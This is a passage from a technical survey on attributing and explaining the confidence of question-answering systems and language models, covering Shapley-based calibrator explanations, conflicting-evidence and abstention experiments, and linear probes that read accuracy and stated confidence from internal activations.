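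A random forest needs a value for every input, so we have to choose how to compute its output without passage length. We can average the output over all the passage lengths in some reference data, or only over lengths that tend to occur alongside the features we have kept. Suppose the calibrator ignores answer length, but long answers tend to come from long passages. Answer length then gets no credit under the first option, but it can get some under the second because it helps predict passage length. The first option is more faithful to the calibrator's computation, although it can combine feature values that never occur together. Under either option, the starting point of 0.50 is an average over the reference data, so different reference data would give a different explanation of the same 0.85.

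### Calibrators that use embeddings

Seven features leave out almost everything about the question's content. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) ran each question and passage through the QA model and averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens into a single embedding of 768 numbers. They then trained a separate set of decision trees to predict from this embedding whether the answer was right.

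On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the system could answer 38.4% of questions at 80% accuracy using the top probability. An extended version of the features from Kamath and colleagues raised this to 40.9%, and the embedding alone raised it to 43.1%. The best version, at 44.3%, combined both with a second embedding, computed after translating the passage into another language and back.

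The embedding that produces these gains also makes the calibrator harder to explain. One can estimate Shapley values for its 768 numbers, but learning that the 212th added 0.03 to the confidence doesn't help a user. Each number is also an average over all the words, so none corresponds to a particular word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embedding helps the calibrator recognise questions about rare entities and questions that share few words with the passage. This is plausible, but confirming it for a particular answer would take further experiments.

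### Using explanations of the QA model as features

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) kept the features readable but added information about how the QA model had reached its answer. They started with LIME and SHAP, two methods for estimating how much each input token contributed to a model's output. Both methods create many copies of the input with some tokens masked and run the model on every copy. Ye and Durrett used 2,048 copies per question.

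The next step is to fit a simple approximation to the QA model's outputs on these copies:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked. The fitted weight φ_i is the attribution to token i. If f(z) is the QA model's output on a copy, the fit minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

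where Ω(g) is a penalty on large weights and π(z) determines how much each copy counts. LIME and SHAP differ in their choice of π. LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original text. SHAP uses

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of unmasked tokens, because this choice lets us interpret the attributions as Shapley values. It favours copies that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With ten tokens, a copy with one token left counts 70 times as much as a copy with five left.

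Ye and Durrett then summarised the attributions in terms that people can understand. They labelled every token by its location (question, passage or answer) and its part of speech, and added up the attributions within each group. This produced 78 features, such as the total attribution to proper nouns in the question. They gave a random forest these features, another 78 that describe the same groups of words without the attributions, and the seven from Kamath and colleagues.

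Their QA model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, again trained on SQuAD. For each new dataset, they trained the calibrator on 500 questions and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Each score below is the area under a curve that plots answer quality against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. Answer quality is measured by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Higher scores are better.

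| Calibrator | SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, no calibrator | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven features | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Seven features and word groups | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| All features, with SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| All features, with LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The LIME version beat the seven-feature calibrator by 7.1, 2.1 and 1.4 points. Without the attributions, the word groups added at most one point, so the attributions account for about half the gain on TriviaQA and nearly all of it on the other two datasets.

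The large gain on SQuAD-Adversarial makes sense. This dataset adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but is typically about a different person or place and contains a wrong answer. A QA model that relies heavily on the names in the question is less likely to pick that answer, and attribution to proper nouns in the question was the calibrator's most important feature on this dataset.

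An explanation like "Confidence is low because the answer barely depended on the name in the question" is much better than one based on passage length, because it describes how the QA model behaved on this question. However, the calibrator learned a rule specific to the kind of trick used in SQuAD-Adversarial. Calibrators trained on that dataset did worse on TriviaQA and HotpotQA than the top probability alone. The LIME calibrators trained on either TriviaQA or HotpotQA did better than the top probability when tested on the other.

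Sorting words by part of speech also discards their meaning, as Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) point out in *CATFOOD*. They added an embedding of the words with the highest attributions, which improved calibration for QA models trained on extra, machine-written questions but made part of the calibrator's input unreadable again.

### Attributing the uncertainty itself

Some features affect how uncertain a prediction is without affecting the prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) gives an example in which one feature sets the average outcome and another sets the spread around it. Ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to the first feature, although the second determines how far to trust that prediction.

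Their solution is to replace the prediction with its entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the earlier two-feature example, the entropy of whether the answer is right is 1 bit with neither feature, 0.93 with A, 0.97 with B and 0.61 with both. Averaged over the two orders as before, A removes 0.21 bits and B removes 0.18.

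Entropy and confidence are not interchangeable, though, because confidences of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same entropy. Entropy attribution would give no credit to a feature that moved an answer from one to the other. It can explain why a calibrator's confidence is near 0.5, but not why it is above 0.5 rather than below it. It seems better suited to the QA model's distribution over possible answers, where high entropy means that the probability is spread over many answers.

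Answers usually have several tokens, and attributing the entropy of each token separately can also miss inputs that affect how the tokens depend on each other. Suppose a model has to give a first name and a surname, with two equally likely options for each. If all four combinations are equally likely, the entropy of the full name is 2 bits. If a clue in the passage establishes which surname goes with which first name, only two full names are possible and the entropy falls to 1 bit. But the first name and the surname each have an entropy of 1 bit with or without the clue, so attributing their entropies separately gives the clue no credit for halving the uncertainty.

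Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, define three kinds of attribution to deal with this. The first treats each part of the output separately, the second measures the uncertainty in each part given the parts before it, and the third treats the whole output at once. They prove that a feature's contributions under the second approach add up to its contribution under the third. In the example, the second approach would credit the clue with removing 1 bit of uncertainty about the surname. Their experiments use time-series forecasts, but the second approach would suit language models because they also produce their output in order.

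A method called ShaQ applies Shapley values to the uncertainty of current language models. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use it to find out which phrases in a question make the answer uncertain. One language model picks out ambiguous phrases, and another writes several possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The value of clarifying a set of phrases A is the expected fall in entropy:

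$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\bigr]$$

where x is the question, Y is the answer and c_A is a clarification of the phrases in A. The Shapley values then divide the total fall in entropy among the phrases.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the need for Shapley values with a man in a suit who walks into a bank. If he is a robber, "bank" can hardly mean a riverbank, so clarifying one phrase also helps clarify the other. Their method can capture how clarifications combine to affect the answer, but it generates the clarifications of each phrase independently, so it gives "riverbank" the same probability whether the man is a robber or a customer.

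On AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, ShaQ's total attribution separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.78 using GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. The results were weaker on AmbigQA, which contains ordinary factual questions. ShaQ scored 0.66 with GPT-4, against 0.61 for the best alternative, but with GPT-5.4 mini it scored 0.636, slightly below the 0.646 of an older method that produces a single score for the whole question.

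ShaQ also covers only uncertainty that comes from the wording. If a model is unsure about Australia's capital because it learned conflicting facts, no phrase needs clarifying, so the method has nothing to attribute.

### Crediting pairs of features

A Shapley value gives each feature one number, which doesn't show how much of the feature's effect depended on its combination with others. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) attribute uncertainty to pairs of features as well as individual ones. They measure uncertainty as the variance among the predictions of several networks. They first attribute each network's prediction to the input features with an ordinary method, then calculate how the attributions vary together across the networks. This produces a table with an entry for each feature and each pair, and the entries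 add up to the variance if the original attributions add up to the predictions.

Suppose two networks predict how likely an answer is to be right. The first attributes 0.3 to feature A and 0.3 to feature B, so it predicts 0.6. The second attributes 0.1 to each, so it predicts 0.2. The variance between the predictions is 0.04, of which A and B contribute 0.01 each and the pair contributes 0.02. If the attributions to B are swapped between the networks, the first has 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and the second has 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Both now predict 0.4, so the variance is zero. The attributions to each feature still differ by as much as before, but the pair now contributes −0.02, which cancels the contributions from A and B.

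Bley and colleagues evaluated the method on numerical predictions, such as house prices and wine quality. For question answering, it would explain why several calibrators disagree, not why they report the confidence they do. If every calibrator gives an answer a confidence of 0.7, the variance is zero and there is nothing to explain, even though the answer may well be wrong.

### Testing attributions by deletion

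If an attribution is faithful, removing the inputs with the highest attributions should change the output more than removing others. Sachdeva and colleagues use two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the answer's probability after masking the most important tokens. Sufficiency is based on the fall after masking everything except those tokens. If masking the important tokens lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, and masking everything else lowers it only to 0.65, the important tokens were influential and almost enough on their own. Sachdeva and colleagues repeat both tests with the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

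Researchers testing attributions of a calibrator's confidence should rerun both the QA model and the calibrator, because masking text changes the passage's features as well as the answer probabilities. If an attribution correctly identifies the causes of uncertainty, removing them should make the model more certain. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) tests this on image classifiers by blurring the pixels with the highest attributions first and measuring how quickly the entropy falls.

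These tests can mislead because deletion produces inputs unlike any the model was built for. Masking half the words in a passage may lower confidence because the masked words were important, or because the remaining text is gibberish. Ye and Durrett suspect that this affected their results. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on all three question sets, and they point out that SHAP gives heavy weight to nearly empty copies of the input, which may not be meaningful questions.

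Sachdeva and colleagues reduce the problem by never masking the question or the answer, since a QA model can't do much without a question. But their test therefore can't check attributions to words in the question, which were among the most important features in Ye and Durrett's calibrators. Using masking to test LIME and SHAP is also somewhat circular, because both methods calculate their attributions by masking. A good score may only show that they predict how the model responds to masked text, which users never type.

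More natural changes to the input can help. Perez and colleagues use a generative model to find a similar image that the classifier is sure about, then gradually turn it into the original through realistic intermediate images. Their attributions did better in deletion tests than direct adaptations of LIME, SHAP and a gradient-based method. ShaQ adds clarifications to the question instead of deleting anything.

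But a natural replacement adds new content. If we replace "Australia" with "France" in a question about capitals, the question still makes sense, but it has a different answer and may be easier. A rise in confidence would then reflect the addition of "France" as well as the removal of "Australia".

### The calibrator is not the QA model

Even a perfect attribution of a calibrator's output may reveal little about how the QA model works. On SQuAD-Adversarial, the most important feature in Ye and Durrett's calibrator was attribution to proper nouns, but on TriviaQA and HotpotQA it was the top probability. They used the same RoBERTa model throughout and retrained only the calibrator. The same answer could therefore get a different confidence, and a different explanation, without any change in the QA model.

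Zhang and colleagues used embeddings from the QA model's final layer. When they took the embeddings from a general-purpose language model instead, performance fell only slightly. Apparently, most of the information the calibrator needed was in the question and passage and didn't depend on how this particular QA model had processed them.

The features that come directly from the QA model are the hardest to explain. The calibrator built by Kamath and colleagues was of little use without the answer probabilities, but attributing its confidence to them doesn't explain where they came from, just as a formula doesn't explain the raw score. LIME or SHAP could estimate which words the probabilities depended on, but wouldn't show how the network computed them from those words.

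## Experiments that change the evidence, the answer or the task

A direct way to find out what a QA model's confidence depends on is to change one thing and ask again. If the model gives "Canberra" a confidence of 0.7 with a certain passage in the prompt and 0.5 without it, the passage raised the confidence by 0.2. This method works on commercial models whose internals are hidden, and it tests the QA model itself instead of a separate calibrator.

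### Passages that disagree

Confidence should fall when a system retrieves passages that contradict each other. Chen, Zhang and Choi tested this in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), mainly on Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that reads up to 100 Wikipedia passages and writes a short answer. They took questions it had answered correctly and replaced the answer with another name, date or number in some or all of the passages that contained it. For a question about when the Bills last won their division, "1995" might become "1936". On Google search questions, they altered a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the passages containing the answer, which made up about 17 of the 100.

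With half of the passages altered, the system kept its original answer 52% of the time and switched to the replacement 25% of the time. Its confidence barely reflected the conflict. On the search questions, the probability of the answer fell 48% of the time when a quarter of the passages were altered, 50% when half were, and 52% when all were, which is close to chance. A trained calibrator did slightly better, with its confidence falling on 56% to 57% of these questions. Both measures fell more often on trivia questions, the answer probability on 62% to 74% and the calibrator's confidence on 74% to 81%.

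These figures show how often confidence fell, but not by how much. Which answer the confidence refers to is also unclear. Chen and colleagues describe it as confidence in the correct answer, but after they altered every passage the system almost never gave that answer, so its probability should have fallen nearly every time. The figures make more sense as confidence in whatever answer the system gave. If so, a system sensitive to disagreement should have lost confidence most often when 50% of the passages were altered, and less often at 100%, where the passages agree again. The results for the search questions don't show this pattern.

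The system probably relied on a few passages, so contradictions in the others had little effect on its confidence. When Chen and colleagues altered all but the three passages that received the most attention from the network, the system still gave its original answer 69% of the time.

They also edited the sentences to no longer support the answer, for example by writing that the Bills "did not win" or "might win" in 1995. Even when they edited every sentence containing the answer, the system repeated it 71% of the time after negation and 84% to 87% of the time after the other edits. The calibrator's score fell in 30% to 40% of cases according to the paper's main text, but in 63% to 70% according to its appendix. These ranges add up to roughly 100%, so the main text may give the share of cases where the score did not fall.

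To fix the problem, Chen and colleagues trained new calibrators to reject examples with conflicting passages. They used three kinds of conflict: replaced answers, ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and Wikipedia passages from 2018 and 2021 that gave different answers. The table shows accuracy in deciding whether to answer.

| Basis for the decision | Ordinary questions | Replaced answers | Ambiguous questions | Outdated passages |
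|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 66% | 28% | 13% | 20% |
| Original calibrator | 63% | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Calibrator trained on replaced answers | 64% | 99% | 14% | 29% |
| Calibrator trained on ambiguous questions | 60% | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| Calibrator trained on all three | 65% | 98% | 54% | 73% |

Half the cases in the last three columns contain a conflict, so accepting every answer would normally score 50%. Scores as low as 4% suggest that a question counted only if the calibrator got both its versions right. The calibrator trained on replaced answers was nearly perfect on that kind of conflict but almost useless on ambiguous questions. It had probably learned to spot signs of editing, such as a wrong year in a passage about the 1995 season.

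### Showing the model its own answer

Confidence can also change when the evidence stays the same. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing Gemma its first answer or replacing it with "xx". They also described a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They told Gemma that this model had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they hid its answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, but the figures here come from the preprint.

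Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Showing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although this added no new information about the city. Confidence here is the temperature-scaled probability of the first answer.

Opposing advice had too large an effect. Suppose the model's initial confidence is p and the adviser is right with probability a. By Bayes' rule, confidence after opposing advice should be

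$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, opposing advice should lower confidence to 0.63. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its updates after opposing advice were on average 2.58 times as large as the rule prescribes, which would lower confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37. Supporting advice produced updates close to the prescribed size, at 1.1 times.

The formula also gives the point at which a model should stop switching, because p′ is above one half exactly when p is greater than a. Gemma needed much more initial confidence than that to keep its answer:

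| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Confidence needed to keep the answer, by Bayes' rule | Confidence at which Gemma kept it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When there are two options, advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing, and the prompt included a note that 50% was chance. Gemma still usually switched to the advised answer unless its confidence in its own answer was above 0.77.

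Follow-up experiments tested why a visible answer raises confidence. To check whether the model was simply copying the answer, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong answer as its own. The model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one, so it was still using the question. When they attributed the answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself.

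*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Attributing the model's answer to the user when asking for confidence improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining. So part of the 0.7 for "Canberra" may come from the model having given that answer itself, and a developer could measure that part by attributing the answer to someone else and asking again.

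### Harder questions and the option to abstain

A model's confidence changes less with question difficulty than it should. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found in a preregistered study that models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. This pattern can occur when confidence varies less than accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 45% but confidence falls only from 85% to 65%, the model goes from 10 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that three models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. In the same study, telling a model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, shifted its confidence in line with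 stereotypes.

Researchers can also change the task to test whether a model uses its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the calibrated probability of its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

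GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention with a standardised effect of 0.99. This was about ten times the effect of any of the other predictors, which were the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text, and the question's wording and topic. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. By the fitted curve, the model would answer about a quarter of questions at 57% confidence, half at about 77% and about three quarters at 97%.

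Confidence was therefore the best predictor tested, but it did not fully predict which questions GPT-4o chose to answer. The model's accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, which implies that withholding exactly the least confident answers would have raised accuracy above 80%.

To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's internal activations along a direction built by contrasting high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26.2%.

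The researchers defined high confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and the model abstains exactly when abstaining is the most probable option. Any direction that widens this gap will reduce abstention, so the reduction doesn't show that the direction represents confidence in the ordinary sense. The 67.1% doesn't show this either, because it measures the contribution of a shift in the same gap.

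In a final experiment, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had 20 paraphrases of the instruction written and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Whether a model abstains evidently depends on the wording of the instruction as well as on the model's confidence.

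### Confidence that predicts commitment

In the same study, verbal confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for the calibrated probabilities, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) investigates why. In the first phase, a model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit to the answer, which would then go to a user, or to abstain. The first phase does not mention this decision.

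Kumaran tested four models, without step-by-step reasoning, on factual questions and on harder science and mathematics questions. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, he compared how well confidence predicted abstention with how well it predicted correctness. Verbal confidence predicted abstention better than correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For calibrated log-probability (the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option), the median difference was only 0.02.

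The 0.13 could have a dull explanation. Suppose verbal confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever it is below 0.6. It would then predict abstention perfectly and correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore separated the two measures by regression. He fitted a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from log-probability, and kept the remainder for each answer. If the line predicts 0.75 and the model reports 0.95, the remainder is +0.20. He then did the same in the other direction. These are the median AUROCs:

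| What remains | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, after removing what log-probability predicts | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability, after removing what verbal confidence predicts | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of verbal confidence that log-probability can't account for predicts what the model will do, but not whether its answer is correct. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. He argues that if verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, this unexplained part would be noise and would predict neither the model's behavior nor its correctness.

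That argument works only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. If the model abstains when its verbal confidence is low, as in Kumaran's own description of the noisy-estimate account, then an error that lowers the report also makes abstention more likely. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, which is what he found. The results are therefore compatible with a model whose verbal confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, if the same noise affects its decision to abstain. The remainder's AUROC for correctness fits this explanation less well, because it was as low as 0.40 in some combinations and independent noise should leave it near 0.5. But a curved relationship between the two measures might also produce these low values, since the regression removes only the linear part.

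Some of what verbal confidence and abstention share could also come from their similar prompts. Both prompts include the model's earlier answer, while the log-probability comes from when the model first chose that answer.

Whether the extra component is a readiness to commit or a repeated mistake matters less to someone using the confidence score, because either one makes verbal confidence a better guide to the model's behaviour than to the truth. In four reasoning models, verbal confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. Log-probability is a poor reference for those models, though, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

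### Different computations behind the same behaviour

These experiments establish which changes move the confidence score, in which direction and by how much. They can't usually establish the computation responsible. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (2022), a study of how people judge their own decisions, separates overconfidence that comes from misreading the evidence from overconfidence that arises when people turn their judgement into a rating. In a simple case, the two are impossible to tell apart. Suppose one model doubles the log-odds of every answer before converting them to a probability. Another computes the right probability p and then reports

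$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

When the right probability is 0.70, both report about 0.84. The two calculations are algebraically identical, so their reports agree on every other question too, and no experiment based only on those reports could distinguish them.

The boost a model gets from seeing its own answer is also ambiguous. The model might treat its earlier answer as evidence about the city, or it might have learned from its training text that speakers rarely reverse themselves, which would make it more likely to repeat an answer without reassessing it. Under either explanation, the effect would disappear when the answer belongs to another model. Distinguishing them requires experiments on the network's internals, such as tests of whether a model stores a confidence judgement soon after answering and retrieves it later.

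One reply is that an explanation is useful if it correctly predicts confidence on new inputs, whatever the mechanism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues provide some support for this. They fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether its answer was visible. Without refitting, the same model closely predicted Gemma's confidence on mathematics questions. A developer who knows this can hide earlier answers before asking for a confidence score, even without a theory of self-consistency.

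The reply is right about uses like this as long as new inputs resemble the tested ones in relevant ways. A successful predictor can fail badly when they don't, as the calibrator did when it scored 99% on replaced answers but 14% on ambiguous questions. Knowing the mechanism can help to anticipate such failures. It matters even more for changing the network, because the model that doubles the evidence and the model that inflates its report need repairs in different places.

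## Reading confidence from internal activations

Two networks can assign the same confidence for different reasons, so researchers have also looked for confidence in a network's internal activations. They usually use a linear probe, which predicts a quantity, such as the chance that an answer is right, from a weighted sum of activations in the residual stream.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the residual-stream vector x at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt. Each vector gets a label y, such as the share of the model's repeated answers to that question that were right. The probe predicts w·x + b. A common method called ridge regression picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

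$$\sum_i (w \cdot x_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. In a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, x has about 4,000 numbers, so without the penalty the probe can match the labels of 1,000 questions exactly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore choose λ on a second set of questions and report the fit on a third. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. With an R² of 0.55, the squared errors are 45% as large as they would be if the probe always predicted the average.

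If a probe predicts the labels well on new questions, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. The network may never compute that sum, and the information may not be about confidence. Suppose x records whether a maths problem is about geometry, and the model solves 30% of geometry problems and 80% of the others. A probe would learn to predict 0.3 for geometry problems, but it would get only the topic from the network and would learn the link between topic and accuracy from the labels.

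A probe is in effect a calibrator that uses activations as features. Zhang, Gong and Choi's calibrator worked almost as well with embeddings from a different network, so a probe's success may also depend largely on the question's content.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for accuracy and verbal confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, they told the model only to solve a problem, and they measured its accuracy on that problem as the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. In another, they told it only to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve the problem. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

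In Qwen2.5-7B, the position of the activations along a single direction at layer 21 correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. On test questions, R² reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for verbal confidence. Verbal confidence is probably easier to read because the model is about to write it down, whereas accuracy depends on 50 solutions it hasn't started.

The weight vectors of the two probes were almost perpendicular. Their cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors with the same direction, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the network probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

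Perpendicular weights don't establish this. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, both with variance 1, and the coordinates correlate at 0.9 across questions. Accuracy depends on the first coordinate and stated confidence on the second, so the probes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, yet their predictions correlate at 0.9. In general, the correlation between the outputs of probes with weights u and v is

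$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the coordinates. This equals the cosine for every pair of probes only if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A cosine near zero is also unremarkable in itself, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

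Miao and Ungar anticipate part of this problem. In an appendix, they compare ten directions that predict confidence with ten that predict accuracy. The angles between the two sets were about as large as between random sets, but this comparison has the same weakness as the cosine. The confidence probe also kept 96% to 99% of its R² after they removed all ten accuracy directions. That result has the same weakness, because in the two-coordinate example, removing the first coordinate wouldn't affect a probe that reads the second.

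Their other checks are more convincing. They searched for the combinations of accuracy directions and confidence directions that correlate most strongly on test questions. The correlation would be 0.9 in the example, but the highest they found at any layer was 0.40. They also predicted accuracy from the confidence directions and stated confidence from the accuracy directions. This would explain 81% of the variance in the example, but it explained at most 5.6% in their data. Their conclusion mostly holds because these two checks, unlike the cosine of 0.04, show that the readable information about accuracy overlaps little with the readable information about stated confidence.

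### Rating and solving in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also compared directions by subtracting the average activation for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence questions, and doing the same for accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two differences rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When the model also had to solve the problem, the cosine was negative at every layer and fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and conclude that reasoning about a problem disrupts the model's confidence.

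The name seems wrong. Their combined prompt instructs the model to give its rating first and then solve the problem. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate anything. The conditions differed in their instructions, so the result suggests that being about to solve a problem changes how the network represents confidence.

The size of the change is also hard to interpret, because differences between averages reflect everything that varies with the quantity of interest. In the two-coordinate example, the differences would be proportional to (1, 0.9) for accuracy and (0.9, 1) for confidence, so their cosine would be 0.99 even though the cosine between the probes is 0. A value of −0.63 could therefore come from some third property. For example, if the combined prompt led the model to give longer problems higher ratings,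 and it solved them less often, the coordinates that record length would push the two differences in opposite directions. Miao and Ungar hypothesize that activity related to effort inflates confidence on hard problems.

### A probe for forecasts

If activations predict accuracy, a probe might give users better confidence scores than the model does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to predict news events. Each prompt contained a question and usually some news articles. The probe summarised how the layer-21 activations varied together across the text, up to a point late in the model's reasoning.

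On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But the two were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe's advantage was in calibration. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 only 44%. A method such as isotonic regression can correct errors like these without access to activations, so comparing the probe with uncorrected stated confidence overstates the benefit of using activations.

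Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. After isotonic regression, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative. Applying an increasing function to the token probabilities would not change their ranking, so here the activations did contain information that the token probabilities lacked.

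Probes trained on two general-purpose models with no extra training in forecasting also ranked forecasts better than the models' stated confidence did. The AUROCs were 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. In some cases, the reasoning had already revealed an answer or a probability, which the probe could have picked up. When those cases were excluded, the probe's advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

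It is less clear what the forecasting probe detects. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article contained the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore do well by detecting articles that seem to settle the question. That would be a sensible basis for confidence, but the probe would be detecting a property of the prompt, which the network may not have turned into an estimate of its own reliability.

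Changing the evidence is a stronger test of a probe than using a fixed set of questions. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article or inserted a misleading one in 1,792 cases. Changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the stated forecast at 0.57, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. This makes the probe useful for auditing, but it doesn't show that the stated number came from the activity the probe reads, because an article could affect both separately.

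Their results are also relevant to reasoning contamination. When they forced a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model to answer immediately, its average confidence on each question correlated at 0.90 with its confidence after full reasoning, with no systematic shift. Reasoning therefore changed stated confidence little, at least in that model.

### Features for uncertainty and error

A probe's weights are spread over thousands of numbers and have no obvious meaning. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split activations into parts that people may be able to name. An SAE converts an activation x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x:

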